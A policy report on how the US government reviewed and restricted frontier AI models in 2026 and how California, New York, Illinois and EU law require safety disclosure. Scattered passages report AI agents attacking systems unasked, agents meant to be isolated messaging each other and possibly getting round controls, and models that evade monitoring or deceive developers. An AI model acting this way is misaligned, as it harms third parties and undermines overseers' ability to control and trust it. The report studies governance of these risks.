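Eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an executive order on how companies could show such models to the government before releasing them. Ten days later, on 12 June 2026, his administration used a separate power to take two newer Anthropic models off the market. By the end of the month it had also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, and OpenAI had agreed. No statute specified what officials should do with early knowledge of a frontier model, so they decided case by case and published very little about their reasons.

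### What the executive order allows

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary arrangement in which a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as a power company that wants to look for flaws in its own systems. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

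The 30 days are counted back from the date a company's partners get the model, although press accounts often count them from public release. If a company plans to give its partners a model on 1 October, the government can have it from 1 September, and the public may not get it until much later. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that hands over a model two days before its partners get it still complies with the order. If officials haven't finished testing by the partners' date, they cannot use the order to make the company wait.

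The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models are covered. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, and several other officials. The decision depends only on a model's cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered. The order does not mention CAISI. Its parent agency, NIST, has a consulting role in designing the process but no role in the NSA director's decision.

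The tests that determine whether a model is covered are classified, although officials can share assessments with developers. The order does not classify the rest of the framework, but it doesn't require anyone to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor a company has to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place.

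Under one clause, the order's section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence or approval. Another clause provides that the order creates no legal right enforceable against the government, so a company that thinks officials have treated it unfairly cannot sue under the order.

Companies won a concession before Trump signed the order. An earlier draft would have asked them for models up to 90 days before release, and they objected that this would slow down their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Trump had also postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy would make America lose its technological edge, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press.

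The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns that a voluntary scheme will have gaps if a major developer stays out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that if companies do take part, government computers would hold sensitive details of many frontier models and so become a good target for hackers.

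### The confidential framework

The agencies had 60 days to turn the order into a working framework and met the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor reported that those companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House meeting on 4 August. Both reports can be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final text. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting, which also included Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement.

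Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from leaks. Protect Democracy, a non-profit suing for the framework's text, collects many of them in a court filing, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026).

| | In the executive order | In press reports on the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold for cyber capability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
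| Who reviews them | The NSA director decides which are covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| How long | Up to 30 days | 30 days |
| Company staff | Nothing | Restricted access, in a high-security setting, with a log of each use |
| Early access for partners | Company and government choose together | Names and criteria secret |
| Appeal | Nothing | Unknown |

The reported restriction on staff is surprising. AI companies use their newest models in their own research, so barring employees from using one for a month would slow that work, and it is hard to see why a company would volunteer for it. The actual text may be milder than the leaks suggest.

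Axios reported that the framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Given the risks, this seems backwards. If officials find a problem after release, a company can switch off a closed model, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so review before release matters more for open models.

Companies that were not invited to the meeting can volunteer a model for review, but they have to decide whether to do so without knowing what the review involves or what officials might ask for afterwards.

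### What the records request yielded

On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four federal bodies for the framework's text, its participants' names and the legal authority behind it. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse announced in July through which AI companies and the government coordinate the search for software flaws. When Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, only the Office of the National Cyber Director had addressed the request. The office said it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources".

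Two weeks later the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything. He learned that the director of the White House science office and the country's chief technology officer had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and received a reply on 30 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government wrote that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and refused to release any part of them. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms that the administration declined to produce the key documents, despite its September agreement with the non-profit.

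The government had to supply an index describing each record. It lists the framework as a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. In another 28 records, nearly all emails, the government told AI companies which partners it had cleared for early access to a model. The first dates from 25 June, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework meant to govern the approvals. On legal authority, the government identified only a draft of the executive order dated 24 May, nine days before Trump signed the final version.

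The government has a decent reason to withhold the emails. It says the names come from confidential customer lists, and publishing them would also show an attacker which organisations to break into to reach an unreleased model.

Its case for withholding the framework is weaker. It cited an exemption for classified information, among other grounds, but in August a White House official had told Axios that the document being "unclassified" did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it. Officials may have classified it later, or the one who spoke to Axios may have been careless. Officials had also already gone through the framework with a room full of competing companies. If it contains the thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities, they could have removed those and released the rest, but the letter claims that nothing can reasonably be separated. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these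 claims by early November.

### Ninety minutes' notice

On Friday 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls exports of sensitive technology, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive. As a result, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 worldwide. These details come from Protect Democracy's filing, which argues one side of a lawsuit and bases them on a legal analysis and on a complaint that the company Legion LegalTech filed against the government on 23 June.

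The accounts are clearer about the directive than about what triggered it. The Congressional Research Service describes Anthropic's model as one "showing advanced cyber capabilities". Forlini (2026) reports in Fortune that the government then worked with the company to "fortify security" before the models returned, which suggests that officials worried about both the models' capabilities and how well Anthropic had protected them. Neither source mentions a particular test result or incident, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic could have prevented the suspension.

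The legal basis was export control, which normally governs goods and technology that leave the country or reach foreigners. According to Protect Democracy, the bureau had never used this authority to control access to a model. The executive order's clause against compulsory approval did not prevent this, because it limits only how that section of the order may be interpreted and leaves the government's other powers intact. Ten days after the government promised in the voluntary framework that companies would not need permission to release a model, one company needed permission to keep a model on sale.

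CAISI's tests seem to have mattered little. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre had apparently tested one of the models days before it went offline and that its director, Chris Fall, had received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer instead attributes the outcome to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI. Fall did not hold technical meetings with Anthropic and other officials until the following Monday. Wiles and Bessent then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

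Much of this account relies on unnamed sources, and people who lose such contests tend to describe them as political. The order of events is significant even without those sources. The government had its own technical assessment of the model and access to the developer, but it held the main technical discussions after it had acted.

Mythos 5 came back first for a group of trusted partners, whom the government did not name. The bureau lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, 18 days after the directive. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) calls this a nineteen-day shutdown, probably because it counts both the first and last days.

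De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, notes that universities, health systems and banks had built services on the models and got no warning. A hospital that used Fable 5 to search its own network for weaknesses would have lost that protection over a weekend, with no explanation and no date for its return.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 at the time. On 26 June, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, CNBC reported that OpenAI would limit the new models to trusted partners because the government had asked it to. There was no public order. Officials could make the request only because they knew about the models before their release, so this case shows more clearly than the Mythos suspension how early knowledge changed what a company did.

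The restriction lasted about two weeks, until OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. CAISI again played only a peripheral role in the decisions to delay and then approve the release, according to Transformer. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had been approved to access frontier models under this informal process, and that nobody had published the criteria for choosing them.

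OpenAI got the gentler treatment. Timing may be one reason, since officials can ask a company to hold back a model that is not yet in use, while a model already in use can do harm during the negotiations. Politics may be another. The administration was in a long dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) accuses the administration of retaliating against AI companies in the past. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, and OpenAI's rivals do not know how to get the same treatment.

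The request was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best models in an afternoon. De Mooy thinks companies have probably concluded that resisting the government would hurt them more than complying. That seems right, at least for a two-week restriction. A request to hold a model back for six months would be a harder test of this view.

Google took part as well. On 21 July it said it had given the government access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber before its release.

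### CAISI stops publishing

Within days of the order's signing, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. CAISI continued testing models for the government.

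Officials finished the framework for deciding what to classify at the start of August. A temporary halt in publishing would have made some sense until then, but CAISI was still not publishing in November. Members of Congress had begun asking why in August.

The White House had intervened before. In April CAISI hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as its director, and the White House forced him out after four days. Officials reportedly objected to his ties to Anthropic. He had moved across the country and given up shares in the company to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In May the White House had CAISI take down its announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also CAISI's acting director.

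In November, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings that embarrass AI companies. Others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre influence and money. That hope has some basis, because CAISI's tests carried little weight in June, when the centre was more independent. But a centre that reports to the White House is most useful to the public if it also publishes its findings, because readers can then see when officials have ignored them.

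Not all companies welcomed the centre's decline. In June, OpenAI argued for giving it more resources and responsibilities, and praised the quality of its tests. OpenAI may have done so because it would rather deal with technical staff it knows than with unfamiliar security officials.

### The British comparison

UK AISI has far more money than CAISI, though estimates of the gap differ. The Associated Press puts the ratio at about eight to one, but leaves out a $10 million government loan to CAISI, spread over two years. Transformer counts half of the loan, which raises CAISI's funding this year to $15 million, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. The two accounts are consistent, since they imply British budgets of roughly $80 million and $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

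Transformer found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies agreed to keep private, but someone reading the cards would not learn about them.

Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra for American review. UK AISI also tested the model. Its finding that Astra carried out attacks nobody had requested became public that month, but the American results are still not public.

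UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps British organisations defend their networks, so a finding about a model can reach the people who need it without a political fight.

US officials stopped a release on 12 June. The British government could not have done so through its testing institute, whose officials are the best informed in Britain but have no power to stop a release. The US officials who acted gave little attention to the best-informed people in their own government. To use early knowledge well, a government would need to get testers' findings to whoever has the power to act, and a bigger budget for CAISI would not achieve that by itself.

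### The case for secrecy and its limits

De Mooy criticizes the framework but accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable, since governments have done the same for decades with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses. Such review requires some secrecy. If officials published their cyber tests, developers could train models to pass them, and attackers would learn which kinds of intrusion the government fears most. Confidential review can also be faster. If officials had learned on a Friday that criminals could use a model to break into hospitals, a public consultation would have been far too slow, and 90 minutes would have been about right.

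These arguments justify keeping the tests secret and acting first in an emergency, but not keeping the procedure secret or never giving reasons afterwards. De Mooy points out that under American export rules, the government has long published thresholds, such as encryption key length or processor performance, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company can use the published thresholds to check whether the rules apply to its product.

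AI has no equally convenient number. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but De Mooy notes that a company can stay below a limit on it, and that further training can give a model new abilities at little extra cost. She would use a public threshold only to decide which models to examine, then test those models for dangerous capabilities. This seems workable. A company would know before it finished training whether to expect a review, though not what the result would be.

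She also wants a deadline, after which a company could release its model unless officials cited a legal power to block the release and gave their reasons. The company could appeal their decision to a different part of the government. Under these rules, the June directive could still have gone out within 90 minutes, but Anthropic would have received written reasons and a list of what it had to fix.

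Secrecy most affects people outside the industry. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, says the public cannot judge the quality of the government's tests or see who is shaping the framework. If a company announces that its model has completed federal review, buyers may assume the model is safe, even though the test covers only cyberattacks and may have lasted two days. The administration also hasn't said how it will monitor the voluntary accord that six companies signed in September.

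### Does the risk of restriction discourage candour?

Companies have to decide how much to tell officials who might suspend their product. Suppose a suspension would cost a company $200 million, and a frank answer in a briefing would raise the chance of suspension from 5 to 10 percent. The frank answer would then cost the company $10 million on average, while a vague answer would cost nothing extra unless someone discovered that the company had withheld information.

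Published criteria would let a company whose model is clearly below the threshold speak freely without fear of an arbitrary decision. But they might make a company slightly above the threshold less candid, because it would know exactly how much it had to understate. This is a good reason for officials to run the tests themselves.

There is little direct evidence that companies have become less candid. Analysts told the *Wall Street Journal* in June that the new process could change release plans if companies feared that security officials would delay a risky model. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look into how the Anthropic suspension affects industry's compliance. Neither reported that any company had withheld anything.

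The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability, and from public disclosure, when they share information about cyber threats. The law was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior administration official said in July that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Officials evidently believe that companies share less when sharing exposes them to harm. The same reasoning should apply to a company that tells the government how dangerous its model is.

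Even so, companies have continued to volunteer information. The leading American developers accepted the framework in August, after the suspension. The government was still sending companies lists of approved partners in mid-September, so reviews of some kind were continuing. Altman called the review of Astra "productive". On 1 September OpenAI had publicly rated Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, less than three months after the government forced a competitor to withdraw models with advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI would probably not have volunteered that rating if it badly feared arbitrary restriction.

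Fear of government action may even lead companies to approach officials sooner. OpenAI dealt with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 and was delayed by about two weeks, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using. Companies that approach officials early may still not be candid, however. CAISI also apparently had access to Anthropic's model before the June directive, but this did not spare Anthropic.

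Submitting a model for review is therefore poor evidence of a company's candour. The company can still keep quiet about an incident during training or a weakness in its safeguards, and its public announcement would look just as cooperative. The annual statistics De Mooy proposes, covering the number of models reviewed, the length of each review and the outcome, would help a little. If companies began submitting models later, or stopped submitting the most capable ones, outsiders could see that in the figures without learning anything about how a model works.

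## What changes when disclosure is required by law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, made parts of the system card compulsory when it took effect on 1 January 2026. It was in force throughout that year's releases and break-ins. Its terms are public, unlike those of the White House framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large company that ignores them. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

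### Four laws compared

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their definitions almost word for word (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as one template. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a wider consensus forming around published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

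The EU's AI Act sets broad duties, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Companies can decline to sign the code, but they still have to obey the Act. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties need revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Strictest duties presumed to apply above 10²⁵ operations |
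| Public | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus redacted audit report | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of framework and model report where needed |
| Government only | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework and model report (code); incident reports |
| Deadlines | Model report by release; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Model report by release; incidents in 72 hours, or 24 | Same as New York | Model report normally by release; incidents in 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
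| False statements | Banned, unless in good faith and reasonable | Same | Same | Fines for misleading answers to official requests |
| Audits | None required | None required | Independent audit every year | No annual audit; code usually calls for outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
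| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

The public learns more under the state laws than under the EU's, but European officials learn more than American officials do. California has in effect made system cards compulsory. In the EU, a company that follows the code sends the AI Office a full report on its model, which is in effect a compulsory briefing, but it has to publish only a summary, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risk.

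The state civil penalties apply only to large developers. A laboratory that trained a very capable model but earned less than $500 million would have to publish a basic report and disclose incidents, but it would not face these penalties for failing to do so.

### How little a card has to contain

A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a much less detailed document than Anthropic or OpenAI does now. Every developer of a frontier model must publish its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. A developer can meet these requirements by including all this information in a system card.

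The law doesn't define "summary" or list any tests. A company would not have to give an example question, explain how hard its testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, or name a result that would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues graded three cards in 2025, and none supplied these items, among others. New York's wording is slightly stronger because a company must describe its framework "in detail", but that requirement doesn't cover the card.

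SB 53 does more about timing. Large developers must publish a card by the time they deploy a model, that is, make it available for others to use. A company could not postpone the card by calling a public release experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, unless it could show the release was mainly meant to develop or evaluate the model. That would be hard to argue for a product open to everyone. A company also could not excuse a missing card by saying it had stronger models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because the law defines a frontier model by computing power.

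Kolt and colleagues warned that a duty to publish results can discourage testing. SB 53 also partly solves this problem, because it requires large developers to publish how they assess whether a model is dangerous and then do what they have published. A developer that skips a test it promised breaks the law, though it can still promise very few tests.

The ban on false statements is narrow. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, but told METR privately that it might have. To challenge the public statement, an attorney general would have to show that it was materially misleading and that it concerned catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Anthropic could reply that the statement was its honest best estimate. That defense would probably be enough, so the rule is better at deterring lies than at making companies publish their doubts.

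### Risk from models that stay inside the company

SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, a risk that a public system card need not mention. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, its staff already had a stronger model. The law did not require Anthropic to discuss that model in the system card, but Anthropic should have sent the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using it internally.

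The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. For a model used internally, the framework must also cover the risk that the model evades the company's oversight. OpenAI had a similar concern when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement.

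The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses. In New York, officials have to agree to any other schedule. Companies only have to summarize "any assessment", so a company that made no assessment would have nothing to send. But it would probably be violating its framework, because the framework has to explain how the company assesses these risks.

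The public will not see the summaries, because a late change to the law exempted them from public records requests. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier version would have required companies to publish their risk assessments for internal models. Confidentiality lets a company tell a few officials that its unreleased model keeps evading its monitoring without telling rivals how the model works, which may make the company franker.

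The effect of the summaries depends on what officials do with them, and California's law requires little beyond protecting them and limiting who sees them. A clause on sharing lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but it doesn't mention the summaries. New York's law explicitly lets officials forward the summaries they receive to other parts of government. It is unclear whether a Californian official who read something alarming about an unreleased model could send the summary to CAISI, whose staff would be better able to judge it.

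### Incidents that nobody has to report

The state laws would have missed some of the most important incidents of 2026. Developers have to report a "critical safety incident", which covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
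- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A foreign government could therefore steal a frontier model's weights without triggering the first rule, as long as nobody was hurt. This gap is strange, because knowing about the theft would be most useful before anyone used the weights.

The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal also falls outside the definition. The law covers models a company never releases, but the agent injured nobody, caused far less than $1 billion in damage and, as far as anyone has shown, did not deceive OpenAI.

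It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged messages, which might count as getting around OpenAI's controls. The law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI was testing hacking. It is debatable whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether their behaviour showed a higher risk of catastrophe. If the incident did count, OpenAI had until about 4 August to report it, 15 days after discovering it. Outsiders can't tell whether it filed a report, because incident reports are also exempt from public records requests.

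SB 53's reporting deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, points out that the law doesn't define "discover". A company could spend weeks confirming the facts, as OpenAI did before it wrote to Australia, and argue that it had not yet discovered the incident. New York closes most of this loophole by starting its 72-hour deadline when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened.

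Officials can also learn about dangers and violations from employees. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing staff who report a serious danger or a violation, but it protects only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical incidents. The legislature removed protection for contractors late in the process. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that such changes left the law much weaker than its supporters claim. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation. They may have less protection if they report a danger that breaks no rule, which will be true of many dangers under a disclosure law.

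### A duty to disclose is not a duty to be safe

SB 53 requires companies to keep the promises they make in their own frameworks, whatever those promises are. A company that promises to test every model for biological risk breaks the law if it skips the test on a harmless one, but a company that publishes a biological-risk threshold too high for any model to reach complies even if it releases a dangerous model.

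California's legislators wrote in SB 53's findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but they didn't make due care a legal duty. Other law may impose one, since SB 53 leaves existing liability in place. A victim's lawyer could use a company's published framework to argue that it knew of a danger and failed to follow its own precautions.

New York nearly went further with a bill its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law repealed that ban before it took effect, and Illinois has no such ban either.

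The EU is the exception. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning those large enough to affect the whole EU market, and must keep the models secure. The European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the code lets each company propose how much risk is acceptable if it explains its choice. The duty's effect on safety therefore depends on how often the Commission rejects those explanations.

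### Thirteen minutes of revenue

In August 2026 The Business Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year. At that rate, California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 13 minutes of revenue, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois can seek for a repeated violation equals about 39 minutes. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

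The EU calculates its maximum fine from the previous year's turnover. For a company whose revenue has doubled since then, the maximum is only about five and a half days of current revenue, which is still about 600 times California's maximum.

The American penalties were once larger. California's bill had a maximum of $10 million until late amendments cut it to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* records that New York made the same tenfold cut for a first violation and lowered its maximum for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Even $30 million is less than seven hours of OpenAI's revenue, too little to matter much to a company of that size, so the cuts make less difference than they seem to.

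Whether a fine deters a company depends partly on what the company gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a new model will raise OpenAI's revenue by 1 percent, and the system card needs another week of work. Waiting would cost nearly $8 million in sales, while releasing the model without the card would bring a fine of at most $1 million for a single violation. A company that cared only about money would release it. Under the EU's ceiling, it would wait if it thought there was even a 1 percent chance of the full $1.2 billion fine.

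SB 53 sets the penalty "per violation" without explaining how to count violations. If a court treated a card that was six weeks late as 42 daily violations, the maximum would rise from $1 million to $42 million. Illinois charges $1,000 for each day without a registration statement, so its legislators knew how to write a daily penalty but did not apply one to missing cards.

A lawsuit can also hurt a company in ways a fine doesn't. The state could demand internal emails, and private plaintiffs could use what it found. Investors in a company that is selling shares, as Anthropic plans to, may have their own claims if a statement about risk turns out to be false. Government customers may not want a supplier that has admitted breaking a safety law. These risks probably deter the large developers more than the penalty does, but they depend on someone bringing a case.

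### The first ten months

The clearest early change is that Anthropic separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. In February, with the law already in force, it dropped the voluntary policy's pledge to pause. If the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have removed it but would have had to publish a justification within 30 days.

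If every promise in a compliance framework can lead to a penalty, a company has a reason to put its firm but expensive promises somewhere else. Doing so is a sensible way to manage legal risk, but it weakens the law. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks full of phrases such as "may consider" even before any of them was binding.

A complaint about OpenAI shows how much the wording of a developer's framework matters. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The group said OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, which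 this model had not shown it could do. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

OpenAI's staff may have intended the company's reading of the framework, but a reader could reasonably have expected the safeguards. Before 2026 this would have been an argument about a broken promise, but now the attorney general can ask a court to decide it. The Midas Project cannot, because only the attorney general may sue for the penalty. A news search found no such suit under SB 53, but this is weak evidence that there has been no action, since investigations often stay private for months.

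It is harder to tell whether cards have improved. Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing long cards before the law, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claimed to do. The law should make more difference to companies that published late or said little, such as xAI and Meta. Listing every frontier release since January with the date of its card would be an easy way to answer part of the question.

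The state was not ready at first. Early in the year, according to Mondaq, the Office of Emergency Services had not released its official reporting system, so companies had to use contact details on the office's website. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, lists basic choices that were still open by November, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort information about incidents.

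The report, published on 10 November, recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step, meant to produce evidence for later policy. By that standard, the law succeeds if officials learn something they can use, but outsiders have so far seen very little of what officials have learned.

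Some contributors have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services. They know the subject well, but these ties are relevant to the report's recommendation to trust companies to design their own safeguards.

More evidence is due soon. By 1 January 2027, California's technology department must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, such as the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. From that date, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must also publish annual reports, the first on the incidents it has reviewed and the second on reports from whistleblowers. Both will give anonymised totals, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not whether one company had all of them. New York's first annual report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

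### Who checks the companies

Illinois is the first state to require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year, starting in 2028. The auditor can see unredacted versions of what the company has published, access that neither California nor New York guarantees to anyone outside the company. A company that redacted an embarrassing result as a trade secret would therefore still have to show it to the auditor.

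Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must disclose its methods, any conflicts of interest and any significant departures from the rules. The company then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. The company may also forbid the auditor from copying documents or taking notes away.

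The audit covers compliance, so an auditor could certify a company that fully complied with a weak framework. In the bill's engrossed text, the audit covers only the section on frameworks, cards and public statements. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor might not have to check whether the company had reported a break-in. The audited section does include the ban on misleading statements, so a thorough auditor would have grounds to ask whether a card's conclusion about risk matched the evidence.

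There may not be enough qualified people to do the audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence the law requires. METR needed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks to answer a single question about one company.

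In September 2026, California adopted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The laws described in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* set rules for auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one, although the headline suggests that audits are compulsory. Illinois will create demand for auditors in 2028, and California's registry could help to supply them.

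SB 53 does not require audits, although the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024 did. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, said in February that audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also thought it was too soon to judge SB 53, which had been in force for just over a month.

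### Objections to compulsion

According to a California Assembly analysis, industry groups including TechNet opposed SB 53 unless the legislature amended it. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying.

Cost is a poor objection to the resulting law. The $500 million revenue threshold spares small companies most of the work, and the large ones already wrote frameworks and system cards. Latham & Watkins expects Illinois's law to require no significant new spending for more than a year from companies that already comply with California's and New York's laws. The audit will cost more, but it is the part that gives readers something new.

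Companies also complain about having to follow different rules in each state. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork. For now, the state laws are very similar. Some deadlines differ, but a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will normally meet them in all three states. The objection would be much stronger if 20 states each defined a frontier model differently.

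Trade secrets are a more serious concern, and the laws address it by allowing redactions. A company may remove whatever it must to protect its secrets, its security or public safety, but it has to describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The compromise is fair in principle, but the company itself decides what to redact, and nobody will routinely check those decisions until Illinois's audits begin.

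xAI has tested a related argument in court. At the end of 2025 it challenged a separate Californian law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. It argued that the law would destroy the value of its trade secrets and force it to speak against its will. The first argument carries over badly to SB 53, because AB 2013 has no similar allowance for redacting trade secrets.

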